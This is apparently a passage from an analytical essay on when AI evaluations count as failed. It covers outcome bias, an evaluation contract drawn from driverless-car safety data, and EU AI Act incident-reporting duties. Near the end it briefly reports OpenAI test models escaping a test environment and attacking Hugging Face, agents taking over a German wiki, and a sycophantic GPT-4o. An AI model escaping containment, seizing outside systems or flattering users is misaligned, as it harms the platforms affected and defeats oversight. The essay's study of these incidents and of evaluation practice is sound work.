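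A final objection is that people who judge the evaluation afterwards know about the failure, which may bias them. In *Hindsight ≠ Foresight* (1975), the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff had participants read about a historical conflict and told some of them how it had ended. Those participants judged the ending they were given to have been more likely from the start, even when it was false, an error known as hindsight bias. Baron and Hershey described a related error in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (1988). Their participants rated a doctor's decision to operate as worse when the patient died, although the doctor had known the same risks in either case.

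Both biases can make a reasonable evaluation look careless, but they don't affect whether a written forecast was right. If developers forecast a rate of 0.1% before release and the real rate is 1%, the forecast was wrong. To judge the quality of the work more fairly, a company could give reviewers the evaluation file from the day of release, mixed with files from releases that went well, without telling them the outcomes. If the reviewers rate the failed release no worse than the others, the failure is weak evidence of carelessness.

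Outcome bias also leads people to overlook bad evaluations whose conclusions happen to be correct. Developers might test a program on only 20 mazes, announce that it never gets stuck, and turn out to be right. Nobody would then investigate the evaluation, and Burden's claim wouldn't give them a reason to, because it applies only after something has gone wrong.

### A narrower standard

People who say that an evaluation failed may mean that its prediction was wrong, that the evaluators were negligent, or that the company should not have released the system. Any of these can be true without the others.

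| Judgement | What to compare | Example in which only this judgement is true |
|---|---|---|
| The prediction failed | The recorded forecast with the rate in use | A careful test happens to draw few hard cases, and the true rate lies just outside the 95% interval |
| The evaluation was negligent | The work done with what competent evaluators would have done with the same knowledge and budget | Developers try 20 mazes, report that a harmless program never gets stuck, and happen to be right |
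| The decision to deploy was bad | The risks with the benefits, as they appeared at the time | A sound test forecasts one dangerous error in every 100 uses, and managers release the system anyway |

To account for these differences, we could say that an evaluation fails when its stated scope, failure rates or uncertainty prove wrong, or when it includes none of them. Its scope is the set of tasks, users and software versions that the results cover.

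By this standard, the large held-out test on small mazes failed only if its developers claimed that the program solves mazes in general. If they claimed less, the mistake was using the program on large mazes. Under Burden's claim, both are failures of the evaluation process. OpenAI's evaluation of the flattering GPT-4o failed even by the narrower standard, because it included no estimate of sycophancy.

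One missed interval doesn't show that the stated uncertainty was wrong. A developer who publishes sound 95% intervals for the rates of 20 behaviours should expect one real rate to fall outside its interval. If the behaviours were independent, four or more misses would occur only 1.6% of the time, so they would be good evidence of overconfidence. To check their stated uncertainty, developers therefore need to record a series of forecasts before release and compare them with real rates afterwards, as OpenAI has begun to do.

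Developers could meet this narrower standard by claiming very little. A report that the failure rate is between 0% and 50%, or that the results apply only to the test itself, is almost impossible to prove wrong. Burden's claim has the advantage of not allowing this. The narrower standard therefore needs a rule that developers release a system only if the stated scope covers the intended use and the upper end of the stated failure range is acceptably low. If they release a system that doesn't meet these conditions, their own evaluation report is evidence that they made a bad decision.

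### The evaluation contract

*When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) proposes that evaluators write an evaluation contract, a list of the assumptions that connect a measurement to a claim. This would record much of what this standard needs. Lin, Guo and colleagues designed the contract for comparing systems already in use and explain it with three kinds of data about driverless cars.

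California has collected reports of disengagements, occasions when a vehicle's automated system stopped driving during a test. These reports don't reliably rank companies, because each company chooses its own vehicles and routes. A company that tests on difficult streets may report more disengagements than a rival with a worse system. The reports also left out some tests, including those on private roads and in simulation.

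Crash reports to the regulator NHTSA have a different problem because they don't measure exposure, meaning how many opportunities each company's cars had to crash. If one company reports 20 crashes after its cars drove 10 million miles, and another reports five after one million, the first has four times as many crashes but less than half the crash rate. Several reports can also describe the same crash.

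The third example is a study of 7.14 million miles that Waymo's cars drove without a human driver. It compared their crashes with estimates for human drivers. The study supplies the missing figure for miles driven, but the comparison is fair only if the human estimates come from similar roads and conditions. It also covers far too few miles to establish the risk of rare, severe crashes. Waymo took part in the analysis, and the organisation with the best data often has an interest in the result. Lin and colleagues recommend openness about methods, along with outside audits and independent replication where possible.

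The contract has five terms. Applied to Waymo's problem with closed freeway lanes, they would require something like the following.

| Term | What the evaluator must specify | For a claim that the cars obey freeway closures |
|---|---|---|
| Construct | The ability in question, and an outcome that represents it | Count every entry into a closed lane, including those without a collision |
| Exposure | The opportunities for failure | Count the closures that the cars met, not only the miles they drove |
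| Domain | The conditions that the claim covers | List the cities, road types and kinds of closure |
| Capture | How the data came about | Explain how the company detects entries that nobody reports |
| Governance | Access to the data, choice of comparison and independence | Name who can inspect the logs and who chose the comparison |

Lin and colleagues do not estimate a safety rate with the contract or test whether it improves decisions, and they leave open how well it transfers beyond driving. Besides the contract, a release decision would need an expected failure rate with its uncertainty and a list of changes that would require a new test. Lin and colleagues' most practical advice is to decide before deployment what to record. If a car's software doesn't log the closures it handles correctly, it may be impossible to count them later.

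### Why the cause still matters

Even if every unexpected failure did discredit the evaluation, developers would still need to know the cause to choose a repair. The chat assistant that ignored earlier instructions failed in 1% of real conversations, mainly because it failed in about 3% of long ones. A test with the right mix of conversations would have predicted the 1% failure rate but would not have reduced it. Refusing long conversations would immediately cut the rate to 0.11% but turn away 30% of conversations. Retraining on more long conversations would cut the rate to about 0.2% without turning any away, if the assistant still handled short conversations as well as before.

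| Cause | Repair | What would not fix it |
|---|---|---|
| Too few test cases | More independent cases, with limited use until the results arrive | More variants of the same cases |
| Faulty scoring | A corrected grader, and a second grading of the saved outputs | More cases with the same grader |
| Test tasks unlike those in use | Representative tasks, or reweighted results | More cases from the old source |
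| Tasks unlike those in training | Retraining on such tasks, or restricting use to familiar ones | A more accurate test |
| Different software in use | Correcting the software and testing on the live servers | Retraining |
| Managers who ignored a correct warning | Giving evaluators the power to delay a release | Better tests |
| A correctly forecast risk | Restricted use or human checks if the risk is too high | A new evaluation |

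Burden's position allows for these differences, since the same paper describes good evaluation as necessary but not sufficient for safety. But a developer applying the claim might treat every failure as a testing problem and keep improving its forecasts of a fault that it could have removed.

Unlike the other repairs, restricting use or withdrawing the system can reduce harm before anyone knows the cause. A developer who does either should keep an unaltered copy of the system so that investigators can still run the checks.

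### Duties after release under EU law

Under the European Union's AI Act, duties to monitor systems and report serious incidents depend on the kind of AI. Providers of general-purpose models that pose a systemic risk, a category meant for the most advanced models, must track, document and report serious incidents "without undue delay". act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes that the European Commission does not treat a report as an admission of wrongdoing, so whether a failure occurred and whether the provider was at fault remain separate questions. The rules for these models began to apply in August 2025, although Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* explains that models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission has been able to enforce the rules since August 2, 2026, according to its page *The Commissions’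 enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*.

A separate set of duties covers "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring or as safety components in regulated products. Article 72 (reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 72*) requires providers to collect and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its lifetime. This data would also let a provider compare the real failure rate with the one it forecast.

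artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* contains the rules on incidents. A provider must report a serious incident once it has established that the system caused it, or probably did, and no later than 15 days after learning of it. The limit is ten days for a death and two days for a widespread infringement or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The provider can file an incomplete report first. The duty doesn't depend on whether the system met unfamiliar tasks or had a poor evaluation.

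The provider must then investigate without delay, assess the risk and take corrective action. It must also inform the authorities before any investigation that alters the system in a way that could affect later findings about the cause. For example, it would have to inform them before running a retraining experiment that overwrote the only copy of a model.

It is unclear whether providers of high-risk systems already have these duties. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the rules that classify systems as high-risk and the main requirements for those systems until December 2, 2027 in areas such as hiring and education, and until August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products. It kept the Act's general starting date of August 2, 2026 for Articles 72 and 73, so Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"* lists both articles as already in force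 for AI in certain regulated products.

The amended Act, however, will cover most high-risk systems released before the postponed dates only if their design later changes significantly. Read literally, this means Articles 72 and 73 will apply to little before December 2027. It also means that using an older system differently, without changing its design, would not bring it under the Act. Guidance may settle some of this, but the Commission had not published its final guidance on Article 73 when the Future of Privacy Forum described the new timetable in the summer of 2026. The Commission's guidance on monitoring plans is due by September 2, 2027.

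The amendments also give the EU's AI Office powers that could help with missing records. The office supervises most systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model. It can order operators to preserve data and documents, give it access to their systems and explain how those systems work.

Failures during testing are harder to fit into the EU AI Act. In July 2026, unreleased OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The Act exempts research and testing before a system reaches the market, except for tests in real-world conditions. MLex (2026) reports that it is unclear how this exemption applies when a model escapes from a contained test. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, conclude that the Hugging Face incident was reportable but that future ones may not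 be. OpenAI also filed a report after its agents took over a German wiki. TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* notes that unintended behaviour without demonstrated harm has no obvious reporting deadline. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that by late November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.
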